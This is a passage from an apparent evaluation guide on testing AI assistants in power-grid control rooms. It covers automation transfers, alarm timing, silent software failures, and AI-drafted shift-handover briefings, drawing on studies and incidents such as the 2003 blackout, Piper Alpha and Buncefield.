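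The software estimated workload from the combination of tasks under way. When the estimate rose too high, the software either suggested taking over one of the tasks (a voluntary transfer) or took it over without asking (a forced transfer). When the estimate fell too low, it suggested or forced a transfer back. The researchers also varied transparency. In the transparent version, an extra panel displayed the workload estimate and the thresholds for a transfer, while in the opaque version the aviators saw only the transfers. Every aviator worked with all four combinations of transfer type and transparency for ten minutes each, in a balanced order.

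| Outcome, several measures combined | Voluntary or forced | Transparent or opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | p = 0.002, η² = 0.34 | p = 0.098, η² = 0.11 |
| Situation awareness | p < 0.001, η² = 0.58 | p = 0.005, η² = 0.29 |
| Workload | p = 0.205, η² = 0.07 | p = 0.002, η² = 0.35 |

Here η² is the share of the remaining variation associated with the difference between conditions, after removing the other effects and lasting differences between people.

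Vogl and colleagues conclude that voluntary transfers improved reliance and that transparency alone did not raise trust. The conclusion about reliance is weaker than it sounds, because only one of the three components of the combined trust measure differed reliably when tested separately. That component was how much the aviators watched a task while the software was doing it. They spent about 13% of their viewing time on the fuel task while it was automated with voluntary transfers, compared with 26% with forced transfers. Questionnaire scores did not differ reliably, and neither did the time the software spent on the tasks (p = 0.475).

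The researchers interpret less watching of the software as better-calibrated trust, but the experiment can't distinguish this from higher trust because the software's performance never changed. They had set it to score only about 80% on the fuel task, so aviators who watched it less may have trusted it too much. The sample of 24 people was too small to rule out a moderate effect of transparency on trust.

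The situation awareness result is more useful to an evaluator. The simulation froze from time to time so that the aviators could answer questions, including which tasks the software had done in the previous round. On comprehension questions like this one, they scored about 0.84 out of 1 with voluntary transfers and 0.64 with forced ones. People presumably remember a transfer better if they pressed the switch themselves.

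Vogl and colleagues also recommend opaque displays as the default, because in their analysis transparency raised workload and lowered awareness. Their averages only partly support this advice. NASA-TLX workload was about 61 with both displays. Comprehension was better with the opaque display, but the aviators predicted events much better with the transparent one (0.63 compared with 0.29) and multitasked better. Vogl and colleagues claim the opposite about prediction and multitasking in their discussion. This evidence does not justify removing explanations from a control room.

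The flight task resembles a busy spell in a control room, when one person divides attention among several displays. But each aviator worked alone on four largely separate tasks, and lost only points for a mistake. In a control room, an assistant may run a task for weeks between transfers, colleagues need to know who has it, and switching one line changes the load on others. The experiment also didn't test losing the automation to a failure. An evaluator can take from it the hypothesis that operators who confirm a transfer know better which tasks are theirs. The invented room could test this by running equally hard scenarios with and without confirmation.

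Confirming a transfer takes time that a crew may not have during a disturbance. Vogl and colleagues suggest using forced transfers only in emergencies, and giving the operator a clear reason and a quick way to take the task back.

### Calling for help early enough

A call for help is useful only if it leaves the crew time to act. In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) built this requirement into a competition for software agents that ran a simulated grid. An agent had to raise an alarm when it had little confidence in its own actions, and name which of three regions the trouble would start in. With an alarm, the operator does not have to notice a low confidence figure beside a recommendation.

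The researchers assumed that an operator would ideally have 35 minutes to study the problem. If the grid blacked out, an alarm counted only if the agent had raised it between 10 and 60 minutes earlier:

alarm score = 100 × (1 − |35 − warning time in minutes| ÷ 25) × region factor

The region factor was 1 for the right region and 0.67 for a wrong one. Warning about the right region 35 minutes before a blackout earned 100 points, and doing so 20 minutes before earned 40. An agent that gave no valid warning before a blackout lost 200 points. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

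To discourage constant alarms, the researchers gave each agent an "attention budget" that represented the operator's patience. Each alarm used one unit. The budget recovered by 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of three, so an agent could raise at most three alarms in a row.

The budget is a sensible idea, but no real operator received these alarms or took over after one. An agent also got the full 100 points whenever the grid survived, however many false alarms it had raised. A false alarm therefore only used up a unit of budget that the agent might need later, whereas it might lead a real operator to ignore later alarms.

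The 35 minutes will not suit every task either. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* points out that operators can reroute power quickly, but starting a power station sometimes takes hours. The evaluator should set the required warning time separately for each task by timing how long crews need to understand the problem and choose an action, then adding the time the action takes to work.

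An assistant that calls earlier will usually raise more false alarms, because many doubtful situations resolve themselves. Suppose that in 30 days the invented assistant meets 12 voltage problems it can't solve, that crews need 20 minutes' warning, and that they spend 15 minutes on each false call:

| The assistant calls when its confidence falls below | False calls | Real problems called in time | Real problems called late | Time spent on false calls |
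|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 108 | 11 | 1 | 27 hours |
| 70% | 28 | 9 | 3 | 7 hours |
| 50% | 6 | 5 | 7 | 1.5 hours |

Moving from the 70% setting to the 90% setting produces two more timely calls and adds 20 hours of work. That may be worthwhile if a late call could lead to a blackout. But at the 90% setting, nine calls in ten are false, and operators may begin to ignore them. If they ignored one call in five, they would respond in time to about 8.8 real problems, slightly fewer than the nine they would respond to at the 70% setting if they answered every call. Software tests can supply the first four columns, but only a trial with crews can show how many calls they ignore.

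### The alarms that stopped in August 2003

An assistant can alert the operator only while it is working. On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the day of the largest blackout in North American history, alarm software at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy failed without the company knowing. According to IT World Canada, the software gave operators visible and audible signs of events on their part of the grid. It was not AI, but AI assistants that filter alarms now do a similar job.

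| Time | Event | Minutes since the alarms stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly after 14:14 | The alarm and logging software fails | 0 |
| 15:05 | A major line touches a tree and switches off, the first of three | About 50 |
| 15:36 and 15:42 | A nuclear plant phones to report voltage spikes | About 80 to 90 |
| Around 15:46 | FirstEnergy and its neighbours begin to realise that the grid is in danger | About 90 |
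| 16:06 | The loss of another major line starts the cascade | About 110 |

By 15:46, the only remedy left was cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and even that may have been too late. The blackout spread through eight US states and into Canada. According to the official US-Canadian investigation, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, FirstEnergy "did not recognize or understand the deteriorating condition of its system". EEPower's *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault* reports that employees did not know their line-monitoring software had stopped working.

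The regional coordinator, which should have provided a second check, could not use its tool for assessing the grid for most of the time between 12:15 and 15:34. A test of silent failure should therefore include a scenario in which the usual backup is also unavailable and the best clue comes from a phone call.

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report of the organisation that oversees grid reliability in North America, traces the causes to what people and organisations decided or failed to do, including the failure to keep trees away from the lines. It rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation. For an evaluator, this means checking not just the software but also who is responsible for noticing that an assistant has stopped, and what that person is supposed to do next.

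Operators cannot quickly tell from silence alone that the assistant has stopped working. Outside disturbances, the invented assistant gives 25 recommendations in 11 hours, or one every 26 minutes on average. If they arrive at random, the chance of hearing nothing for t minutes is e^(−t/26.4), which falls to 5% only after 79 minutes. An operator who waited for an unusually long silence before suspecting a failure could wait longer than FirstEnergy had between the failure of its alarms and the loss of its first major line.

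The screen should therefore show regularly that the assistant is working. The NRC suggests a running date and time as a simple way to show that a display is working, and a status check that operators can request without disturbing the plant. However, a clock can keep running while the advice is out of date. In one nuclear plant, a status light showed that a power supply was healthy although it could no longer carry its full load. When a second supply failed, the first failed too, and the reactor shut down. A better check for an assistant would run a known test case every few minutes through the whole chain from incoming data to finished advice, without displaying the result as a real recommendation.

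### Taking the assistant away in mid-task

The NRC's review is the most detailed guide to testing the loss of digital support. It came out in December 2025, but the NRC had already adopted the review's guidance in 2020, and most of the evidence predates today's AI assistants. The review recommends tracing how each failure would change what operators see during important actions, then including the failures that matter when validating the whole control room.

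Complete failure is the easiest case, because people usually recognise it. The review focuses particularly on partial failures, which can leave a display looking normal. In the invented room, the evaluator could make the assistant stop, freeze on its last screen, run four minutes late, or continue without data from one substation. Another useful test is a restart after which the assistant has no record that it already sent half of a switching sequence.

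When a system fails matters as much as how it fails. The NRC describes a simulator study of crews using computerised emergency procedures. The software retrieved data, checked the logic of each step and tracked the crew's place in the procedure, so one or two people could do the work of three. When it failed, the crews went back to paper and to three people. They managed well, but the failure came early in the scenario, and the crews were new to the software and still familiar with paper. A crew that had used the software for years could find the change much harder, because its manual skills may have faded.

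The invented room has only three operators. If going back to manual work takes all of them, nobody is left to balance supply and demand or answer the phone. So the evaluator should stage one loss of the assistant early in a calm scenario and another halfway through a disturbance, and record which tasks each operator gives up.

Crews also need scenarios in which the assistant is working correctly and the grid is behaving strangely. Otherwise they can score well by always blaming the software. It is difficult to tell a software fault from a real grid problem. In an experiment that the NRC cites, students who ran a simulated pasteuriser had to tell failed sensors from faults in the process. With three of the four display designs, they diagnosed fewer than half of the faults correctly. They did better only with the design that had the most sensors and a graphic that related their readings to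 each other. In the invented room, the equivalent would be to display the measured voltage beside the assistant's account of it.

How a crew discovers a failure may be more informative than how quickly it does so. At Halden, two nuclear crews each went through five simulated accidents, four of which involved missing or wrong readings. The crews noticed most of the bad readings, usually because someone pointed out a suspicious one to the whole crew, which then compared it with others. Sometimes they operated a valve and saw that the reading did not change as it should. They missed problems when absorbed in the procedure or another part of the accident. Two crews are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the result suggests recording who first voiced doubt and how the others responded.

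A silent failure can surprise each crew only once. Afterwards, its members will look for the next one and probably tell their colleagues. With six crews, the invented room therefore allows only six true surprises. Even if all six crews noticed in time, the real chance of missing such a failure could be as high as 39%, because at that rate all six would still notice about 5% of the time, or (1 − 0.39)^6. Six successes can show that a design is not hopeless, but they cannot replace the automatic check.

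The scenario should continue after the assistant recovers, because the crew still has to decide whether to give the task back. The NRC lists this return of control among the things operators should train for. In the invented room, the operator would first confirm that the assistant has registered the line opened by hand, then tell the other two operators that the assistant is taking over the northern voltage again. The evaluator keeps recording until the assistant has made its first correct switch and all three operators can say who is in charge.

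## Testing shift handovers when the assistant writes the briefing

When a shift ends, the people who know what happened go home, and the next crew learns about it from the log or a colleague, if at all. An assistant that drafts the briefing could spare the outgoing crew some writing at the end of a 12-hour night. The handover is meant to ensure that the next crew knows what it needs to know, and an accurate draft doesn't guarantee that, so checking the draft for accuracy isn't enough to evaluate the handover.

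### How a good handover works

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, divides a handover into three parts. The outgoing crew prepares, the two crews exchange information, and the incoming crew cross-checks that information as it takes over responsibility. HSE recommends that the crews talk face to face, with written support, and share responsibility for the result.

In the invented control room, the outgoing transmission operator first completes the log and picks out the problems still open. The incoming operator reads the recent entries. The two go through these problems at the desk, and the incoming operator asks questions while a colleague takes the phone calls. They check the displays together to see whether the grid matches the outgoing operator's account. Finally, the incoming operator repeats the critical points, accepts responsibility aloud and takes the chair.

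In *Best Practices in Shift Handover Communication*, Parke and Mishkin (2005) reviewed handover research for NASA's Mars rover missions and traced handover errors to differences between the two people's mental models of the system. Conversation helps because questions expose these differences, and tone of voice can reveal how sure somebody is. Parke and Mishkin also advise crews to pass on problems, hypotheses and intentions instead of listing events. For example, instead of "Opened line 4 at 02:10", a crew could say "We opened line 4 because we suspect its transformer is overheating, and we would leave it open until someone has looked", so that the next crew knows what to do when demand rises at seven.

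In one cited study of US air traffic control, a quarter of all operational errors occurred within 15 minutes of a controller taking over a position. That share is worrying if controllers stay at a position for two hours, but if they stay for only one hour, it is what we would expect from errors spread evenly over that time.

To find out what people do in practice, Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004), in *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, looked for 21 strategies in space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear plants, a US railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto. They found 19 of them in at least one place. Some of the strategies bear directly on what an AI assistant might change:

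| Strategy | Mission control | Nuclear plants | Rail dispatch | Ambulance dispatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face talk with questions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incoming person checks the displays | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outgoing person writes a summary first | Yes | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen |
| Outgoing person gives a view on possible changes of plan | Yes | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen |
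| Outgoing person stays to watch | For an hour | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Incoming person repeats the information back | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen |

At the nuclear plants, a handover took 10 to 15 minutes. Incoming operators scanned the log and "walked the board", meaning they reviewed the control panels and alarms. They had no separate written summary, so an assistant that produced one would add a document to the handover that somebody would have to read.

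Patterson and colleagues did not test whether any strategy works. They also reused notes from earlier projects with other aims, so a strategy marked "not seen" may have been used but not written down. The absence of repeating back is still striking, because hospitals now teach it as "synthesis by receiver", the last step of I-PASS, a handover programme for medical staff. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* reports that the programme's first introduction coincided with 23% fewer medical errors and 30% fewer preventable adverse events. I-PASS combines several measures, so it is unclear how much of this is due to the last step.

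The incoming crew can also correct mistakes. In 16 mission-control handovers, the incoming controllers asked 75 questions. Eight of these, such as "Do you know that for sure?", probed for errors. An evaluator can count such questions before and after the assistant is introduced.

### The valve that nobody mentioned

HSE notes that most accidents caused by poor handovers involved planned maintenance. The best-known case is Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform where explosions and fire killed 167 people on 6 July 1988. Macleod and Richardson recount in *Piper Alpha* that the platform had two pumps for condensate, a liquid that forms when the gas cools. Pump A was out of service for maintenance that had not yet begun. Under a separate permit, workers had removed the pump's pressure relief valve and almost certainly covered the opening with a metal plate, which nobody had tested for leaks.

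At about 21:45, pump B stopped and the night crew could not restart it. The public inquiry concluded that they probably turned to pump A. As little as 30 kilograms of condensate leaked past the plate, and the first explosion followed at about 22:00.

According to CCPS's *Remembering Piper Alpha* (2013), a safety bulletin for the process industries, the crews had discussed the pump work at the shift change but not the valve, which was also left out of the control-room and maintenance logs. The suspended permits were in the safety office, where staff filed them by trade, not location. The night crew knew, correctly, that work on pump A had not started, so a restart looked reasonable. The platform's design and its manual-start fire pumps also contributed to the disaster. But Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, wrote in The Chemical Engineer that the crew's ignorance of the missing valve was partly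 due to a lack of communication at shift handover.

An assistant that summarised those logs perfectly would also have left out the valve, and an evaluator who scored the summary against the logs would have given it full marks. Evaluators therefore have to compare a briefing with what happened during the shift, including phone calls and work outside the control room, not just with the records the assistant has read.

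Piper Alpha also supports giving such an assistant more records. Software with access to both permits could have searched for everything connected with pump A, which a tired operator was unlikely to do with paper files.

### A checklist log at the Engen refinery

The older remedy for missing items is better structure, which Plocher, Yin and colleagues (2011) tested in *Effective Shift Handover* at the Engen refinery in Durban, South Africa. Twenty experienced operators worked in pairs on a simulated distillation unit. The first operator dealt with a power failure or a burst steam pipe, shut the unit down, wrote the log and briefed the second operator, who restarted the unit. The two then swapped roles and dealt with the other fault.

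In the first trial, the pairs used the refinery's ordinary electronic log, which had general headings such as "Safety" and "Equipment". In the second, they used a log with detailed headings from a checklist, and if they had nothing to report under a heading, they had to confirm that.

| Measure | Ordinary log | Checklist log |
|---|---|---|
| Expected items that the first operator logged | 57% | 76% |
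| Items that the second operator recalled after the handover | 42% | 51% |
| Questions that the second operator answered correctly later | 49% | 56% |
| Length of the handover | 280 s | 324 s |

Only the improvement in the log itself was statistically significant, even at the researchers' lenient 10% threshold. They call the other two improvements trends, with p-values of 0.12 and 0.11. The article labels these p-values one-tailed, meaning that the researchers tested only for an improvement, but the values match the results of two-tailed tests on the printed statistics. The one-tailed values would be about 0.06, which would meet the 10% threshold.

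The design, however, favoured the checklist. The checklist always came second, when the operator writing the log had just received a handover and answered questions about it. Plocher and colleagues fixed the order so that operators would not carry the checklist's headings over into the ordinary log. This concern is reasonable, but fixing the order did not remove the practice effect. The team also wrote the scenarios so that every checklist heading had at least one matching event, but real shifts produce events that fit no heading.

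The experiment's backers also had an interest in the result. Three of the five researchers worked for Honeywell, which sells the logbook software, and an industry consortium paid for the work. Thompson and Plocher's later white paper, *Structured Approach to Shift Handover Improves Situation Awareness*, presents all the improvements as demonstrated and doesn't mention that two were only trends. But they do report problems that arose after the refinery introduced the log. It was much longer than the old one, not everybody accepted it, and operators put too much information into the "Other" fields.

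The most useful result for evaluating an AI assistant is the difference between the first two rows. The log improved by 19 percentage points, but the second operator's recall improved by only nine. If only about half of the improvement in a log carries over to what the next operator remembers, a score for the text alone will overstate the benefit to the next crew.

*Handover tools and techniques for high-risk industries* (Doyle, 2019) summarises a University of Southampton review of 83 papers. The Southampton researchers warn that rigid forms can turn a handover into one-way transmission and leave out context.

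### AI-written notes in hospitals

The most informative tests of AI-written handovers are recent and come from hospitals. *Technological Solutions to Improve Inpatient Handover in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Agha-Mir-Salim, Alberto and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies published up to January 2024 and found no successful clinical use of AI among them.

Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a system to write notes for patients moving from a New York emergency department to a ward (*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*). They scored the notes with software, and three emergency physicians rated the AI-written and physician-written notes for 50 patients from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

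| Measure | AI notes | Physicians' notes |
|---|---|---|
| Software: word-pair overlap with reference notes (0 to 1) | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Software: consistency with the patient's records (0 to 1) | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Physicians: correctness | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Physicians: usefulness | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Physicians: safety | 4.06 | 4.50 |

The software scored the AI's notes higher, while the physicians rated their colleagues' notes higher on every measure. Hartman and colleagues explain that physicians write briefly, use jargon, and include knowledge that is nowhere in the records. The software penalises all three, although the last may be the most valuable part of the note. The reference notes also gave the AI an advantage, because it was trained on notes that the same team had edited.

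Checking only for hallucinations would have missed the AI's worst problems, which were omissions and faulty logic. Invented facts were rare and nearly harmless. In 13 of 150 ratings, the physicians judged the AI's omissions to be one step short of life-threatening, and in 11 they judged its faulty logic to be equally serious. They never gave that rating to the notes their colleagues had written.

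The system used Llama 2, which was already old by 2026, and the first author works for a vendor. A current model would probably make fewer logical mistakes, but it still could not include what the physician knew and never wrote down.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*, describe a system in everyday use at three hospitals in Taiwan. Before it was introduced, nurses took an average of 3.5 to 4.3 minutes to complete one patient's handover document, depending on the hospital and shift. Afterwards they took 1.2 to 2.5 minutes. They changed 51% to 86% of the system's drafts before confirming them.

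These figures show that nurses saved time and that many of them read the drafts, but not whether the final documents were good, because Chen and colleagues did not analyse what the nurses corrected or missed. A draft that a nurse left unchanged may have been right, or the nurse may not have read it. The study also has only one month of data from before the change.

The old form had a blank field where nurses wrote what the next shift should do. In the new form, the language model drafts those recommendations too, so the nurse no longer has to start by working out what matters most for the patient that night. This change deserves more attention than the researchers give it.

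DIHI, the innovation institute at Duke University's health system, reports that 98.4% of its assistant's outputs for an intensive care unit passed manual fact checks. This is the developers' own account, and it contains no measure of what the incoming physicians knew. The physicians disliked receiving the summaries through a Microsoft Teams channel, so the developers are looking for another way to deliver them.

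Software can also analyze the handover conversation instead of replacing the notes. In *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts*, Conway, Hada and colleagues (2026) used language models to identify which checklist items came up in 203 artificial handover conversations. The best model had an F1 score of 0.85, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of items it found with the share of its findings that were correct.

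It did much worse at spotting expressions of uncertainty, such as "he seems okay", with a score of 0.41. This is partly because people disagree about what counts as uncertainty. Two experienced nurses labelled the conversations, and their agreement was only 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a speaker openly admitted not knowing something, the score rose to 0.84.

Conway and colleagues consider it more dangerous for the software to report an item as covered when it was not than to miss an item that was covered. The first mistake gives false reassurance, while the second only leads to an extra question. They suggest a list of "items to check" that the receiver can go through before taking over.

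### From the ward to the control room

The finding that people know things the records lack almost certainly applies to control rooms. In the invented room, for example, operators learn about some repairs only by phone. Software scores and expert ratings should also conflict in control rooms, because the same scoring methods would give high scores to the same long, literal summaries.

The time savings are less likely to transfer. A nurse in Taiwan writes five to seven similar documents per shift, each about one patient. A grid crew hands over one interconnected system, so the briefing has to explain how its items affect each other. An assistant that wrote a good paragraph about each of 20 substations could still miss that two repairs, each harmless alone, would be dangerous together.

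Control rooms, unlike most wards, also have displays that show the state of the whole system at a glance. Patterson and colleagues observed that ambulance dispatchers handing over a shift did not normally tell each other where the vehicles were, because a map showed it. They mentioned a location when the map was wrong, and added facts it could not show, such as a broken stretcher. An assistant that drafts its briefing from the data behind the displays will tend to repeat what the next crew can already see and leave out facts the displays don't show.

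For similar reasons, Patterson and colleagues recommended automated logs only as a supplement to the conversation. Automated logs in 2004 could not pick out significant changes, unexpected events or urgent priorities. Language models are much better at this, so the recommendation should be tested again. According to *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of AI for analysing software logs, the task is still difficult because logs are noisy and dense, most entries matter little, and a summary is useful only if it stays faithful to the evidence.

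Experience from two gas power plants suggests how to divide the work between conventional software and a language model. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant that explains how a plant's controls work. In an early version, a model reconstructed the connections between control functions from 6,979 pages of printouts, and only 51% of the connections it reported were right. The plant's control engineers then mentioned that their design software could export the same information directly. Fu and Gabriel now use conventional software to collect the facts and the language model to interpret questions and explain results. Their assistant does not write handovers, but the same division would suit one that does. A direct query can list every open permit, and the model can then put the list into words.

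### Scoring the text

The evaluator needs a list of everything the incoming crew should know, which in a simulator comes from the script and the recordings. Experts agree on the list and mark the critical items before they see any draft. They should then judge each draft without knowing whether a crew or the assistant wrote it. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) used such a blinded comparison with emergency physicians.

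Suppose the list for a night shift in the invented room has 20 reference items, five of them critical. The assistant's draft contains 18 of the 20, including four critical ones, and one false statement:

coverage = reference items in the text ÷ all reference items = 18/20 = 90%

precision = true statements ÷ all statements = 18/19 ≈ 95%

critical coverage = critical items in the text ÷ all critical items = 4/5 = 80%

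The draft omits one critical item, a repair that the neighbouring control room mentioned on the phone. It also wrongly lists a line as back in service, when the repair team has only asked for permission to return it. Either error could lead the next crew to switch the wrong line. With two handovers a day, an assistant that omits one critical item each time omits 730 a year, so coverage of critical items needs its own pass mark.

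The evaluator should score both the assistant's raw draft and the version the crew signs. The review is working if the crew adds the phone call missing from the draft and corrects the wrong line, but it is only a formality if they sign the draft unchanged.

Statements that there is nothing to report need special care. In the Engen log, operators had to think about each heading before they could confirm that it was empty. The Taiwanese system automatically fills in "No radiology reports available" when it finds none. If a control room assistant wrote "no open permits" in the same way, it would be wrong whenever a permit existed only on paper. "No open permits found in the permit system" would still be accurate, and the reader would know to check elsewhere.

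### Scoring what the crews know

After the briefing, the evaluator asks the incoming crew one question about each reference item. In the example, the crew answers 13 of the 20 correctly, or 65%, although the text covered 90% of the items. The evaluator should also ask about the false statement, to see whether the crew now believes the line is in service.

Whether 65% is good depends on how crews do without the assistant, so those handovers need to be measured too. Adamson, Lardner and Miller (1995) assessed existing handovers at BP's Grangemouth refinery against a model of good practice, as part of improving them. Asking crews how complete their handovers are can't replace this measurement. *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback*, a study of handovers from operating rooms to intensive care, warns that learners may overestimate how complete their handovers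 are.

The outgoing crew should be tested too. To write a briefing, an operator has to go back over the shift, decide what is still open and form a view of what caused it. Someone who only checks a finished draft may skip this step and be less able to answer the next crew's questions. This is a hypothesis, since none of the hospital studies measured it. Evaluators can easily test it by asking the outgoing operators the same 20 questions just before the handover, without the notes.

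The invented room might get these results from equally eventful shifts:

| Measure | Crew writes the notes | Assistant drafts them |
|---|---|---|
| Reference items in the text | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Critical items in the text | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| False statements | 0 | 1 |
| Outgoing crew's correct answers | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Incoming crew's correct answers after reading | 10 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
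| Incoming crew's correct answers after the full handover | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The assistant's text covers more, and the incoming crew learns more from reading it. But the handover conversation and the look at the displays then add only one correct answer, compared with five when the outgoing crew wrote the notes. The managers required the incoming crew to name at least as many open problems as at baseline. If the same pattern holds for the open problems on the list, the assistant fails that requirement.

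### Finding out what went wrong

Several causes could produce this pattern, and they need different remedies. The outgoing crew may have known too little to answer questions. The incoming crew may have asked fewer questions because the text looked complete. Or the assistant may have stated a doubt as a fact, such as by shortening "we think the sensor is drifting, but nobody has checked" to "sensor drift".

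Recordings of the conversation help to separate these causes. If the incoming crew asks as many questions as before but gets worse answers, the problem is the outgoing crew's knowledge. If the incoming crew asks fewer questions, especially ones like "Do you know that for sure?", the written briefing has probably discouraged them. To check whether doubts were lost in the handover, the evaluator can include several uncertain diagnoses in the scenario and ask the incoming crew how sure the outgoing crew was of each.

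The evaluator can also deliberately put errors in the draft by removing one critical item and adding one false statement. The outgoing crew can catch these first because they worked the shift, and the incoming crew can catch them later if the displays contradict the text. Recording who catches each error shows whether both checks still work or whether each crew relies on the other to find errors.

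Questioning the incoming crew after the reading stage reveals what they should ask about, so the evaluator should do it in only some sessions and measure the full handover without interruption in the others.

A third way of preparing the briefing is worth including in the trial. Before seeing any draft, the outgoing operator takes two minutes to write or dictate what is still open, what probably caused it and what the next crew should do. The assistant then adds facts from the records and points out anything that conflicts with the operator's account. The person who was there still makes the judgements, much as mission controllers did when they wrote one paragraph before each handover. If this brings the outgoing crew's score back up to 18 while the text still covers 18 items, the control room gets the benefit of both. If the score stays at 14, the explanation about thinking was wrong, and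 the evaluator should look for another.

Balancing the order, as in the other simulator trials, avoids the weakness of the Engen design, but the invented room has few crews for such a comparison. The Engen statistics imply that the gain in recall varied from pair to pair with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. With the same variation, if six crews each handed over once in each way, the 95% margin of error would be about 17 points, so a drop from 75% to 65% could easily be chance. If each crew did the comparison twice, the margin would shrink to about 11 points at best.

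The managers' decision rule allows one extension when there is too little data, and this trial would probably need it. In the meantime, each critical item is worth examining individually. If three of six incoming crews don't know about the repair that came up on the phone, the evaluator can justify adding a field for phone calls to the log without a significance test.

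## Checking continuity over several shifts

In the invented control room, a problem that takes a week to fix passes through 14 handovers, so a small risk of losing it at each one adds up. If an open item has a 95% chance of surviving each handover, its chance of surviving all 14 is 0.95^14, or 49%. To give it a 95% chance of lasting the week, each handover would have to preserve it 99.6% of the time. An evaluator who scored handovers one at a time would need about 820 items without a loss to show that rate with 95% confidence, so it makes more sense to follow items across many shifts.

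The 49% figure assumes that losses are independent and that nobody rediscovers a lost item. In practice, prominent items are less likely to be lost at every handover. Suppose half the items are never lost and the other half each have a 10% chance of being lost at each handover. The first handover still loses 5% of all items, but 61% last the week. Only 23% of the vulnerable half, which might include a warning somebody gave by phone, last that long.

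Rediscovery changes the result more. If each shift has a 20% chance of rediscovering a lost item, crews will know about 80% of the items at the end of the week. But crews mostly rediscover items that the displays show. The crew on Piper Alpha had almost no chance of rediscovering the missing valve before they needed to know about it.

### The gauge that stuck 14 times

Continuity can also fail when no single handover looks bad. On 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. The official account, the Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, reports that the tank's level gauge had stuck at 03:05 while the tank was filling, so its alarms did not sound. A separate switch that should have stopped the flow also failed.

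The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once every 15 shifts. Control room supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and sometimes called a contractor. They logged some of these faults, but none appeared in the defect log that managers could have checked, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge failed. The handover form recorded only the situation at the end of a shift, when the gauge was often working again, so each crew could pass on an accurate form that did not show the pattern.

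A false belief also survived several handovers at Buncefield. In *Pass It On! Revisiting Shift Handover After Buncefield*, Wilkinson, who had worked on the investigation, and Lardner report that control room staff on the night of the explosion were wrong about which pipeline was filling which tank. The handover form had no proper section for the busiest pipeline, and supervisors tended to pass on information by word of mouth when they were short of time. On the Saturday before the explosion, the same supervisor handed over the job at one handover and took it back at the next. Wilkinson and Lardner note that 12-hour shifts can make this pattern more common, and that a mistake may then go unchallenged.

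Each of the eight supervisors also used the tank alarms differently. Some let the level rise past the "high" alarm, or occasionally past the one above it. The written procedures did not specify when this was acceptable. An incoming supervisor who saw a tank above its "high" alarm could not tell from the alarm alone whether a colleague had planned this.

An assistant that counted stuck readings across shifts could have revealed the pattern, but so could much simpler software. Later versions of the gauge system could raise an alarm when the level did not match the filling data. An assistant that summarised only the handover forms would also have missed the pattern.

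### How returning controllers catch up

NASA's mission control shows how people can reconstruct what happened while they were away. Ohio State University's *Uniting Computers, People at Mission Control* (1998) describes Emily Patterson and David Woods's study of shift changes during space shuttle missions. Controllers started catching up while off duty by checking from time to time on the systems they were responsible for. When they arrived, they read the logs, then questioned the outgoing controller intensively for about five minutes, although the shifts overlapped by an hour.

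They asked open questions such as "What's going on?", and the answers included events that nobody could yet explain. Woods described shift changes as times when incoming staff discover the previous shift's mistakes and make their own. Reading the logs first probably helps them find those mistakes, because a controller who knows what colleagues believed two days ago can ask what has happened since to confirm it. The supervisor who took the job back at Buncefield could also have read earlier entries, but no procedure required it.

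In 1998, the researchers thought computers would struggle with such open questions. Language models now answer them fluently, so a returning operator may ask the assistant for a summary of the past three days and skip the logs and the conversation. The summary can save a lot of reading, but it cannot include a doubt that nobody recorded. The evaluator could give some returning crews the summary and others the original log in the simulator, then count how often each group questions an assumption from an earlier shift.

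### Errors copied from summary to summary

An assistant doesn't get tired at the end of a night shift, and it can search months of logs in seconds. This advantage disappears if it writes each briefing mainly from the previous one. In the invented room, a guess about a transformer could turn into an instruction within two days:

| Shift | Briefing | Checks on the sensor so far |
|---|---|---|
| Monday night | Transformer 3 reads hot. We suspect the sensor. | None |
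| Tuesday day | Transformer 3 reads hot, suspected sensor fault. | None |
| Tuesday night | Transformer 3 has a sensor fault. | None |
| Wednesday day | Known sensor fault on transformer 3. Ignore high readings. | None |

Each change is small, and a crew that compared only two neighbouring briefings might accept it. By Wednesday, four briefings seem to support the diagnosis, but they all come from one guess. Changing a single word can be enough to mislead. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, an AI summary of a patient's records changed a "moderate" narrowing of a heart valve to "severe".

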